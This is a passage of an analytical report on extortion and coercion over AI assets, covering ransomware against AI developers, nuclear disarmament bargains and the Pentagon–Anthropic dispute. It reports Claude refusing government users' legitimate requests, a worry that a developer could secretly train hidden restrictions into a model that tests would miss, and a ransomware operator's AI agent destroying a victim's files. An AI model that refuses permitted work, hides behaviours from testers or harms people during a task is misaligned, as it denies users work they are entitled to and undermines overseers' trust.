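According to Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026), Australian police arrested two alleged members of TeamPCP on 26 August and estimate that more than 1,000 organisations were affected. The new advertisement for Mistral's code appeared three weeks later. If the seller really had the files, at least one copy was still in circulation after the arrests. In Wilmington, the arrest ended the threat because the FBI also recovered the uranium.

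The same campaign also hit OpenAI. CNews reports that the attackers reached two employees' computers, which had access to a limited set of internal code repositories. OpenAI replaced the security certificates exposed in the attack. CNews mentions no ransom demand, perhaps because the attackers got less from OpenAI or because they preferred to use the login details elsewhere.

### A $25 million demand that included AI models

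In the closest known case to a ransom over a model's weights, a group called FulcrumSec claimed in June 2026 to have stolen 1.3 terabytes of data from Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy. The group said the data included private AI models for medical work and drug discovery, and it first demanded $25 million, according to *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations* (Uren, 2026).

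That is a thousand times what TeamPCP asked for Mistral's code, but FulcrumSec was offering to keep quiet about more than the models. The group also claimed to have details of five undisclosed drug programmes and of new ways to deliver drugs in the body. It named one price for everything, so there is no way to tell how much it was asking for the models.

FulcrumSec put unusual effort into justifying its price. It said it had used a team of AI agents to study the stolen models and concluded that the data could save a competitor three to five years of work. A competitor that believed this might pay a great deal, so the claim also made a sale look more likely. The group also called Novo Nordisk's security "absolutely catastrophic", which Uren reads as an attempt to raise the prospect of lawsuits. Both claims gave Novo Nordisk a reason to estimate D higher, but no reason to expect that FulcrumSec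 would keep quiet once paid.

A thief with a developer's internal documents could produce a similar report on the damage a leak would do. It would be more persuasive than his own guess, but the developer would have to remember that the thief chose what to include. He would have no reason to mention, for example, that an open model was likely to catch up in six months.

The person behind FulcrumSec used the same chat server as TeamPCP, according to KrebsOnSecurity. The very different prices may therefore be due more to the files and the victims than to separate criminal markets. Novo Nordisk earns far more than Mistral, and its rivals could use the data to develop drugs that each bring in billions of dollars.

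### Ransomware that locks AI models

In July 2026, the security company Sysdig found ransomware made to attack AI developers' files. The program, ENCFORGE, locks about 180 types of file, including saved versions of models and the data used to train them. According to *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* (Mascellino, 2026), it can't copy files out of the victim's systems, and its operator has no leak site. The victim therefore risks losing the model, but not having it published.

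A developer in this position would be paying for a key that it could test at once. In the model by Ryan and colleagues, it should pay at most the value of the locked files times the chance that the key works. Sysdig estimates that rebuilding and retraining a model can cost between $75,000 and $500,000. If the key has a 50% chance of working, a developer facing the higher cost should pay at most $250,000, and one with a good copy elsewhere should pay nothing.

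These estimates come from a company that sells security products, and they are far below the cost of training a leading model. They probably apply to the smaller models that ordinary businesses adapt for their own use. Help Net Security's *JadePuffer returns with ransomware built to target AI models and infrastructure* reports an argument by Michael Clark, Sysdig's head of threat research, that companies often can't restore a locked model from backups as they can business files. He recommends keeping offline copies.

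There is also reason to doubt that the operator, whom Sysdig calls JadePuffer, could return anything. In an attack that Sysdig described earlier in July, an AI agent run by the same operator locked a victim's files but neither saved the keys nor sent them to anyone, so the files were lost whatever the victim did. Uren points out that the ransom note gave a bitcoin address that appears as an example in bitcoin's documentation, so the operator would probably not have received any payment.

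In such a case the key has no chance of working, so the victim should pay nothing, but it may not know that when the ransom note arrives. ENCFORGE uses the same contact address as the earlier attack, which gave Sysdig a way to connect the two. A victim that made the connection would have a strong reason to see the operator unlock a few files before paying. The operator had improved its tools since the earlier attack, so that failure doesn't prove that ENCFORGE's keys won't work either.

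An automated extortionist of this kind also bargains poorly. It can't earn a reputation for returning files if it has made recovery impossible, and a victim who learns this will ignore the next demand. But the damage is the same whether or not the extortion works, so for the victim, a badly designed attack by a criminal who wanted money may be no different from sabotage.

### Has anyone demanded a ransom for frontier weights?

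No public case appears to involve a ransom demand for the weights of a leading AI model, so the deals over frontier weights that the theory describes have no direct precedent on record. Lapsus$ had chip designs and driver code, TeamPCP advertised source code, and FulcrumSec's claim concerned a drug company's specialised models.

Secrecy could explain part of the lack of reports. A developer that received a demand might not disclose it, particularly if it had paid. If each case had a one-in-four chance of becoming public, there would be a 24% chance of hearing about none of five cases, but only about a 6% chance of hearing about none of ten. The lack of reports is thus fairly good evidence against dozens of cases and weak evidence against a handful. The one-in-four figure is a guess, and if the true rate is lower, more cases could have stayed hidden.

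It is also possible that few criminals have had the chance to steal a leading model's weights, which are large and which developers guard more closely than ordinary code. Government spies would be the most likely to succeed, and they would have little reason to announce the theft.

Criminals can also profit from AI models more easily by stealing customers' login details and selling access to models that still run on the developer's or a cloud company's machines. They don't have to contact the victim, prove a theft or promise to delete anything. Greig reports that Google's investigators found fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day and up to $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the access. Some groups specialise in breaking in and pass the access to others who resell it.

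The October attacks on Fireworks fit this pattern, and Greig's report of them mentions no ransom demand. Fireworks runs open-weight models for some customers, and a copy of one would be useless for extortion because anyone can already download it.

A developer could cut off a thief who had stolen login details, but not one who had stolen the model's weights. A thief with the weights might rent out the model for months before he considered asking the developer for money. Renting it out would require expensive computers, and every customer could report him. He would probably be more interested in a ransom if he couldn't run the model himself.

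## Cases of governments demanding a capability or its surrender

When a government asks another party to give up a dangerous capability, the sides often write down their terms, which makes these bargains easier to study than ransoms. North Korea, Ukraine and Libya each agreed to halt a weapons programme or hand over weapons in return for promises from stronger states. In 2026, the US government made a different kind of demand of Anthropic. It already had the company's AI model and wanted fewer limits on using it.

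### North Korea's frozen reactor

In early 1994, North Korea had a small working reactor at Yongbyon, two larger ones under construction and a plant that could extract plutonium from used fuel. That spring it unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods, which held enough plutonium for perhaps five bombs. The way it unloaded them kept inspectors from working out how much plutonium it had already made. The US government considered bombing the site. Instead, the two countries signed the Agreed Framework in October.

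North Korea agreed to shut down the reactor and the plant, stop building the larger reactors and store the fuel rods under seal. The United States would arrange for two new reactors of a type less suited to making bombs, with a target date of 2003, and would supply 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first one was finished. North Korea had to account for its past plutonium before it received the key parts of the new reactors, but it did not have to dismantle the old reactors until after that. Because the steps were staged, neither side had to trust the other with much at once, but North Korea kept everything it needed to start again.

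Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency stayed at Yongbyon and used seals and cameras to confirm that nothing was running. They couldn't search the rest of the country. In October 2002, American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb. They said North Korean officials had admitted it in a meeting, but North Korea later denied this. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in 2006 it tested a bomb.

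Critics of the deal say North Korea took the oil while cheating. There is good evidence that it was buying enrichment technology by the late 1990s, and in 2010 it showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant. Defenders reply that the United States was slow to do its part. The oil often arrived late, most American sanctions stayed in place until 2000, and builders poured the first concrete for the new reactors only in August 2002. North Korea may have pursued enrichment as insurance against promises it doubted, or it may never have meant to give up the bomb.

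North Korea had some reason to doubt the American promise, because the officials who made it could not bind the Congress and later presidents who would have to keep it. The agreement wasn't a treaty, and Congress had to approve the money for the oil. Two weeks after the signing, a party that largely opposed the deal won control of Congress. The president who took office in 2001 was even more hostile to it.

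The freeze at Yongbyon held for eight years, and the two larger reactors, which might have produced plutonium for dozens of bombs a year, never ran. But the deal worked only where inspectors could watch. A state that agreed to stop training a dangerous AI model could likewise open one data centre to inspectors and continue training in another.

### Ukraine's warheads

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine was left with about 1,900 nuclear warheads for long-range missiles and bombers. In January 1994, it agreed with Russia and the United States to send them to Russia for dismantling. In return it got fuel for its nuclear power stations, American aid and relief from some of its debts to Russia. Ukraine also wanted protection, and in the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders and not to use force or economic pressure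 against it. The last warheads left in 1996.

Russia could count the warheads as they arrived, and Ukraine could count the fuel deliveries, but no one could inspect a promise not to invade, which had no end date and no penalty for breaking it. American negotiators insisted on the word "assurances" because "guarantees" might have implied a duty to defend Ukraine. If someone broke the promises, the signatories had to consult one another. Ukraine's main forum for a complaint was the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

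Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. Russian officials have claimed that the Budapest Memorandum only barred them from using nuclear weapons, but its text also rules out force against Ukraine's territory. The exchange of warheads for fuel and money had worked because each side could see what it was getting and withhold the next instalment. But once Ukraine had permanently handed over the warheads, it could no longer withhold them to enforce the promise about its borders.

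It is less clear whether Ukraine gave up a usable deterrent. Moscow controlled the launch codes, and Ukraine couldn't make warheads or replace ageing parts. Many of the missiles had a range better suited to hitting the United States than nearby Russian cities. On this view, Ukraine traded away weapons it couldn't have used, and was in a similar position to a thief who has an encrypted copy of a model but not the key.

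However, Ukrainian factories had built some of the missiles and their guidance systems, and a common estimate is that Ukrainian engineers could have gained control of some weapons within one or two years. In *Foreign Affairs* in 1993, John Mearsheimer argued that a nuclear Ukraine was the most reliable way to prevent a war with Russia, while Steven Miller argued that trying to become a nuclear power might provoke an attack. Miller's point follows from Powell's condition, since Russia would have had most reason to strike during those one or two years. Ukraine was also nearly bankrupt and would have lost Western aid. It probably couldn't have kept the weapons cheaply or safely, but that doesn't prove that it would have been invaded if it had managed to keep them.

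### Libya's surrender and the war of 2011

In December 2003, after nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. The next month, an American aircraft carried about 25 tonnes of equipment and documents to Tennessee. The cargo included parts for centrifuges that enrich uranium. Libya also gave up a bomb design it had bought from the Khan network, which the Tinner family worked with. Libya might have copied the design first, but a copy was of little use without the equipment.

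The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. Each side could check whether the other had kept its promises, and the deal worked for about seven years.

People disagree about why Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's ruler, accepted. Members of the Bush administration credited the invasion of Iraq, which began in the same month as the secret talks. In *Who "Won" Libya?*, Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock give more weight to years of sanctions and diplomacy, and to Washington and London demanding that Libya change its policies, not its government. If they are right, the assurance that Gaddafi could stay in power mattered as much as the threat.

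In 2011, Gaddafi's forces attacked an uprising. The Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, NATO countries bombed the Libyan army, and rebels killed Gaddafi in October. North Korea's foreign ministry said the 2003 deal had been a trick to disarm Libya before invading it.

That probably overstates what Gaddafi had given up. By 2003, Libya had ordered parts for thousands of centrifuges but assembled only a few small test sets, and it was having trouble with the technology it had bought. If it had continued, it might still have had no bomb eight years later, or another country might have destroyed the programme first. The several tonnes of mustard agent it still had in 2011 didn't deter NATO, though a chemical weapon is a poor substitute for a nuclear one. But eight years is a long time, and even a small chance that Libya had a bomb might have kept foreign aircraft away.

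The 2003 deal did not promise Gaddafi protection against a revolt, so the NATO countries could say they had broken no promise. Regardless of the deal's terms, later targets had reason to consider what happened to him. In 2018, President Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, offered Libya as the model for disarming North Korea, and the North Korean government angrily rejected the comparison. A government that punishes one developer after it has complied, even for an unrelated reason, could have the same trouble persuading the next one to comply.

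### What the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic

In July 2025, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin recounts the history, mostly from undisputed facts, in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

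The department was already using Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude models for national security work. Its terms allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could kill without a human making the decision. The department had still given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, despite these limits.

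In autumn 2025, the department wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform and told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the same term go into every department contract for AI services, so the demand wasn't aimed at Anthropic alone.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called the company's concerns understandable but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security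 requires.

The two threats rest on contradictory descriptions of Anthropic, one as a danger and the other as essential, but both worked by making refusal expensive. The contract was worth at most $200 million. Anthropic told the court that the full penalties could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, because other customers would leave too. A $2 billion loss would be ten times the contract's maximum value. Anthropic made this revenue estimate while seeking relief in court, but more than a hundred business customers had already contacted it with worries about the label.

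Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying the company "cannot in good conscience" give the access the department wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. He gave the military and others up to six months to phase them out, and threatened criminal consequences if the company didn't help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth barred anyone who did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The company had already refused, so Trump's early announcement probably didn't prevent a deal, but it made Hegseth's deadline look less reliable.

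The talks continued after Hegseth signed the formal designation. The next day, 4 March, his under secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei to say "I think we are very close here". In the email, which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic vs. DoW #6*, Michael asked for one more change. He wanted to replace "only as permitted under" the law with "in accordance with" the law in a clause on the bulk collection of data. The original wording could mean that the department needed a law allowing each use, while Michael's could mean that it only had to avoid breaking the law.

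### What each side feared

In his memorandum of 2 March, which the department used to justify the label, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. This fear seemed less abstract because an Anthropic executive had asked a software contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) uses press reports in the court record to identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January. The later appeal ruling, in a passage quoted by Asianet Newsable, describes "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working.

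The evidence doesn't support the fear in that form. Anthropic showed, without being contradicted, that it can't see, change or switch off a model once the department has it. Before the designation, Amodei had also told the department that he didn't object to the operation. By the time of the rulings, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could control deployed models.

It then argued that Anthropic might secretly train limits into a future model before delivering it, and that the department's tests might miss them. This is harder to rule out, because testers can find a hidden restriction but can't prove that there isn't one, just as a thief can't prove that he has no other copy of a file. However, the same is true of every supplier, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. In the government's view,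 Anthropic was different because the government could no longer trust it.

Anthropic had its own reason for distrust. Amodei argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law might not rule out what he opposed. For example, officials might lawfully collect many records about a person that together reveal far more than any one of them. Anthropic also couldn't see what the department typed into Claude, so it would have had no direct way to detect such surveillance. It objected to Claude's use in autonomous weapons because it considered Claude too unreliable, a problem that a change in the law wouldn't fix.

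The government answered that elected officials and the courts should settle such questions. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said that operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's offer to consider exceptions made the disagreement worse. Michael said the company's leaders told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. Anthropic was trying to be flexible, but to a commander the offer could sound like a requirement to ask a supplier for permission in the middle of a fight.

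### Two rulings on one dispute

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. The company won in San Francisco and lost in Washington:

| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Section 4713 of the procurement code |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the risk | an "adversary" | "any person" |
| Court | federal district court, San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
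| Result | struck down on 27 August | upheld 2–1 on 25 September |
| Finding on motive | punishment for public criticism | response to a refused contract term |

Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a hearing and exceeded its legal authority. Her ruling also covered Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Lin relied heavily on timing. The department had worked under the two limits for two years, nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the press, and the penalties came the day after Amodei's public refusal. Michael had written in a memorandum that the risk had grown because of Anthropic's hostility "through the press". Lin concluded that officials wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic".

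She also noted that the department was free to choose another supplier. Anthropic didn't win every claim. She rejected its argument that the president had violated the separation of powers (National Law Review, *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"*, 2026).

The D.C. Circuit had already refused in April to suspend the other designation. It accepted that Anthropic would lose money it could never recover from the government but thought the risk of interfering during a war was greater, according to Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* (2026). In September, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation.

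The second law covers the risk that any person may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. He accepted that the company had "noble intentions", but held that the law applies to what a supplier does to its product, whatever its reasons, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Claude had refused government users' requests, and he thought the department could reasonably worry that a defence system built on it might "fail to engage", MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports.

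The refusals are weaker evidence than they may seem. The one in Lin's order involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) also notes that the court relied on refusals that Anthropic had since resolved. Still, the refusals show that training can make a model refuse work its buyer considers legitimate, which is the power that worried the department.

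*US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, on free speech, the majority found the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company favoured AI regulation. This contradicts Lin on the motive for largely the same decision. The different wording of the two laws explains why one designation could fall and the other stand, but not the disagreement about motive.

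Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'* reports that she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May. She argued that Congress aimed the law at threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not at an American company that openly builds limits into its product. She warned that a contractor would now have to "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". The majority's reading of the law does cover a great many suppliers, though Hegseth also had to find that the risk was significant and that no milder measure would suffice.

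### A punished critic or an unreliable supplier

If the department was simply a buyer, it had a good reason to do more than cancel its own contract. Other companies build Claude into products they sell to the military, so the model could remain in military systems after Anthropic's contract ended. Joel Thayer, whose think tank supports the Pentagon, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations that depend on it. Hegseth's demand also concerned a contract term, and he had asked the same of other suppliers. Amodei had argued publicly for AI safety for years without the department penalising him.

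The buyer's argument doesn't explain Hegseth's order of 27 February. Under it, a company that cooks meals on a military base could not have used Claude even for its private customers' accounts. Banning that use doesn't make a weapons system more reliable, but it makes refusal more costly for Anthropic and warns other developers. The president's and Hegseth's attacks on the company's politics also fit a punishment better than a purchasing decision. So the coercion account is strongest for the widest penalties, which Lin struck down, and the buyer's account is strongest for keeping Claude out of the department's own systems, which the D.C. Circuit allowed.

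The government's continued interest in Anthropic is harder to interpret. Within weeks of the designation, government agencies discussed using the company's Mythos model for cybersecurity. Lin thought this inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage, but a buyer can need a product while distrusting its maker, and the distrust matters more as the buyer grows more dependent on the product.

It is also unclear what would have happened if Anthropic had accepted the terms. The government told Lin's court that it feared secret changes to the model whatever the contract said. Lin took this as an admission that accepting would not have saved the company, so it would have had little reason to comply. Michael's email of 4 March suggests otherwise, and Lin thought the officials might have quietly made a deal once they had punished Anthropic in public. Amodei faced the assurance dilemma because one official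 had made an offer while another had announced that the decision was final.

### After the appeal

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to have either the same three judges or the full court reconsider the ruling. Anthropic argues that the majority turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could cover every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major panel rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018.

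Michael said on television on 20 November that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk and that the Pentagon wasn't using Claude for "war activities". He complained that the company's terms ruled out weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But RedState, which isn't sympathetic to Anthropic, reports that the company had allowed weapons development. Michael may have been referring to older or more general terms.

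Anthropic had sold shares to the public the day before, at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, so the penalties had not crippled it. But Lin had blocked most of them within a month, so this is little evidence of how much harm the full penalties would have done.

Anthropic kept its two limits despite the threat, and the department lost the use of Claude for war. Other developers may have been easier to persuade. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic, but an agreement ready that soon can't have been only a response to the ban.

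## Ways of making a deal hold, or of doing without one

Anthropic and the Pentagon spent their last days of talks arguing over a few words in a contract. The words mattered because either side could have asked a court to enforce them. No court would enforce a deal between a thief and a developer, so they need another way to make their promises believable. Without one, the developer has to refuse or make the stolen file less valuable. Most ways of making a deal hold work by lowering q in the formula (p − q)D, where q is the chance of a release after payment.

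### Instalments and escrow

Suppose a thief could sell a model's weights to a rival for $30 million today, but this price will fall steadily to zero over six months as open models catch up. The developer could offer him slightly more than $5 million at the end of each month in which the weights haven't appeared. At any point, the remaining payments are worth more to him than a sale, so he waits, and by the last payment the weights no longer have any sale value.

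But by the end of the sixth month the developer no longer needs his silence, so it won't make the last payment. As in Shavell and Spier's model, a known last date makes every earlier payment pointless too.

Escrow would solve this problem. The developer would give a third party the whole sum at the start, and the third party would pay it out month by month and return the rest if the weights appeared. Some criminal forums offer this service for deals between criminals. A reputable bank or law firm is unlikely to do it for a ransom, because it might be helping to launder money.

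Even with escrow, the thief loses his payments only if someone notices that he has cheated. If the developer has a one-in-five chance of discovering a private sale, a thief who sells on the first day gains $30 million and can expect to lose about $6 million. Instalments therefore do more to prevent a public release than to prevent a private sale. The best evidence for them comes from deals in which each side could see the deliveries, such as Ukraine's exchange of warheads for reactor fuel.

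### An exchange that a program can enforce

A program can replace the escrow agent if a computer can check what the thief delivers. *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Ransom and Extortion Attack on Ethereum Validators* (Bhudia, Cartwright and colleagues, 2023) analyzes an example from the cryptocurrency network Ethereum.

Validators are computers that check Ethereum's transactions. Each validator's owner deposits a stake of 32 ether, the network's currency, and holds two secret keys. The signing key has to stay online because the validator uses it constantly, but the owner can keep the withdrawal key offline. A thief who steals only the signing key can't take the stake, but he can make the validator break the rules. The network then destroys part of the stake, a penalty called slashing. When Bhudia and colleagues wrote their paper, slashing cost the owner at least one ether.

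The thief demands a ransom and sets up a smart contract, a program on the network that moves money when certain conditions are met. The owner deposits the ransom in the contract, and the validator begins to leave the network, which takes at least 27 hours. If the validator leaves without being slashed, the contract pays the thief and the owner can withdraw the stake. If the validator is slashed, the owner gets the ransom back. An owner facing a slashing penalty of 1.2 ether and fees of 0.1 ether should be willing to pay up to 1.1 ether.

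The thief would lose the ransom by cheating, and anyone can see whether the validator has left. Leaving is also irreversible, so the stolen key is useless afterwards. For this deal, q is close to zero. The owner still has to read the contract carefully, because if it paid the thief as soon as the exit was requested, he could take the money and then slash the validator while it waited to leave.

Bhudia and colleagues also consider a contract that pays the thief if nobody slashes the validator for a fixed period. The validator keeps running, but the thief still has the key and can make another demand once the period ends. He can't prove he has destroyed the key, and they call this "an unsustainable, one-sided trust relationship". An owner who expects repeat demands will pay less for each period, and no more in total than for a safe exit.

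Paying a thief to keep stolen weights private resembles this second contract. A program could pay him if the weights hadn't appeared in public by a certain date, but it couldn't check his discs or detect a private sale. Someone would also have to tell the program whether the weights had appeared, and the developer could recover its money by faking a leak.

A program might handle the sale of a key to locked files more easily. In *Ransomware Negotiation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier design for automatically swapping a ransom for a key. They point out that this design prevents any deal if the attacker's lowest price is more than half of what the data is worth to the victim.

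The attack Bhudia and colleagues described was hypothetical. In 2025, an upgrade to Ethereum cut the immediate penalty from 1/32 of the stake to 1/4096, mainly to make it less risky for owners to combine validators. This also reduced the amount a thief could threaten to destroy from one ether to less than 0.01 ether. A further penalty still applies when many validators are slashed at around the same time. If they hold a sixth of all the ether at stake, each loses half its stake.

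### Something to forfeit

Companies sometimes back a promise with a hostage, the economist Oliver Williamson's term for something valuable that they lose if they break the promise. In *Credible Commitments* (1983), he considered a supplier that has to build specialised equipment for one buyer. The supplier will be more willing to invest if the buyer puts up something it would forfeit by cancelling its orders.

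A good hostage is worth a lot to the side that gives it and little to the side that holds it, since a holder who values it may invent an excuse to keep it. In Williamson's example, a king who loves his two daughters equally would be wiser to offer the less beautiful one as a hostage.

A thief could back a promise not to sell by putting up money that the developer keeps if it discovers a sale. But if the developer has a one-in-ten chance of discovering a $30 million sale, the thief would have to put up $300 million to make the sale unprofitable. Few thieves have that much, and one who did would worry that the developer would falsely accuse him to keep it.

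He could instead reveal his name, so that the developer could have him arrested if the weights appeared. That might lower q considerably if he fears prison. But the developer has reasons to report him even if he keeps his word, so this would be very risky for him.

Hostages suit a developer's promises better, at least when outsiders can check them. A developer that has promised an insider that it will halt a training run could deposit $50 million with a trustee, who would give the money to a charity if inspectors found that training had resumed. Because the insider wouldn't receive the money, he would have less reason to make a false accusation. This is only a proposal, and it works only if inspectors can find the training run.

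### Stronger promises and stronger threats

Hammond and colleagues warned that stronger commitments by AI agents can make threats, as well as promises, more credible. Bhudia and colleagues sketch a contract that does both, a program that signs the validator out of the network if the ransom arrives by the deadline and provokes slashing if it doesn't.

In the running example, a thief who could bind himself to delete the weights would raise the developer's limit from $20 million to $60 million. If he could also bind himself to publish them after a refusal, p would rise to one and the limit to $100 million.

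A developer that refuses in the original example loses $60 million on average. With both kinds of commitment available, it could pay almost $100 million for silence, which would leave it worse off than if the thief could not commit to anything. Reliable deals would also make theft more profitable, which could lead to more thefts.

This argument is theoretical, and nobody has measured how large the effect would be in practice. It applies to some devices more than others. Showing a developer how to check that a key works makes a promise more believable without making any threat worse, whereas software that acts automatically at a deadline can make a promise more believable or a threat worse.

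### Guarantors and inspectors

A third party can also make a deal hold by punishing whoever breaks it. Zhang and colleagues study a simple version in which someone records whether attackers keep their promises. In their model, the victim refuses to pay and the attacker destroys the data if there is no working record. When the record works, the attacker releases the data after payment if the trust he would gain by doing so, plus the trust he would lose by cheating, is worth more than the effort of releasing it.

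One suggestion is that an insurer or a public authority could keep the record of whether thieves keep their promises. That could work for payments to unlock files. But if the payments were for silence, every undiscovered sale of the stolen material would be recorded as a promise kept, which could make dishonest thieves look reliable.

A guarantor is more useful when the parties are a developer and a ministry, because a court may hold the ministry to a written settlement. A judge blocked most of the penalties against Anthropic within a month, but a second court let another penalty stand, so a developer can't be sure how much the courts will protect it. Foreign guarantors need their own reason to act, and none of the states that gave Ukraine assurances had a duty to defend it.

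Inspection lowers the chance of secret cheating and can slow a shift in power. If a ministry has to use a model on the developer's machines, both sides can inspect the records of its use, and the developer can respond before the ministry becomes much stronger. The eight-year freeze at North Korea's Yongbyon reactor is good evidence that inspections can work at known sites. Inspecting AI would be harder because the same chips can do permitted and forbidden work, and most methods for telling the two kinds of work apart are still proposals.

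### Refusing in public

A developer could try to discourage thieves by announcing that it will never pay. But once a thief has the weights, the developer in the running example would gain by paying anything less than $20 million. A thief who knows this may not believe the announcement.

Two companies have made a refusal to pay more convincing by promising the money to someone else. One was Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. In May 2025, criminals who had bribed its customer-service agents demanded $20 million to keep customer data private. Coinbase refused and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to the attackers' arrest and conviction.

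A reward can turn a thief's partners against him. If four people know about a theft, each can collect by informing on the others and has to worry that someone else will do it first. But Coinbase's offer didn't depend on whether the attackers published the data, so it gave them no new reason not to publish it. A reward payable only if the data was published would have lowered p more directly, but it would have helped the police less in the meantime.

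In its breach notice, Coinbase also promised to reimburse eligible customers whom the criminals had tricked into sending them money. The company estimated that the incident could cost between $180 million and $400 million, many times the ransom. Coinbase would have borne much of that cost even if it had paid the ransom, since payment wouldn't have undone frauds that had already happened. In December 2025, Coinbase's chief executive thanked police in Hyderabad for arresting a former agent but didn't say whether the reward had helped.

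The payments company Checkout.com refused a ransom demand from ShinyHunters in November 2025. Its *Statement regarding a legacy system incident* announced that it would donate the ransom amount to cybersecurity research at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford. The donation did not reduce the chance of a leak, so it made sense only as charity, publicity or a message to future extortionists that the company refuses even when it can afford to pay.

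Refusing wasn't especially hard. TechRadar's *Hacked company CTO refuses to pay ransom demand* reports that the files dated from 2020 or earlier and affected less than a quarter of the company's current merchants. The size of the donation was unclear, so outsiders can't judge how much the message cost. There isn't enough evidence to say whether either company's response discouraged later attacks.

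### Payment bans

A law against paying ransoms makes a victim's refusal easier to believe, because the victim can no longer change its mind freely. On 3 December 2026, Britain announced that it would ban ransom payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026). Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026) cites a BBC report that the ban will also cover payments to stop attackers publishing data, and that organisations that break it will face fines.

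The UK's proposed ban on ransomware payments isn't law yet. The government began consulting on it in January 2025 and now plans to include it in a National Security Bill, but Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms* reports that the government has given no timetable or details of enforcement. Britain has classed data centres as critical infrastructure since 2024, so the ban might cover some AI companies, but most other private companies could still pay.

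Attackers may not know whom the UK's ban on ransom payments covers. In *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, Martin (2026) reports that the government won't publish a full list of critical infrastructure operators, and that a spokesperson didn't answer when asked how the ban would deter attackers who can't tell whether a victim may pay. At a 2025 workshop held by the British think tank RUSI, some participants doubted that the ban would greatly reduce attacks, because most attackers choose victims opportunistically. They also thought that British victims probably make up less than a tenth of victims worldwide.

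Experience with bans on ransomware payments is limited. Florida and North Carolina forbid state agencies to pay, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. Criminals still attacked Florida's health department in 2024 and published its data. In 2023, about 40 countries in the US-led Counter Ransomware Initiative pledged that their national governments wouldn't pay, but the pledge has no legal force and doesn't cover private companies.

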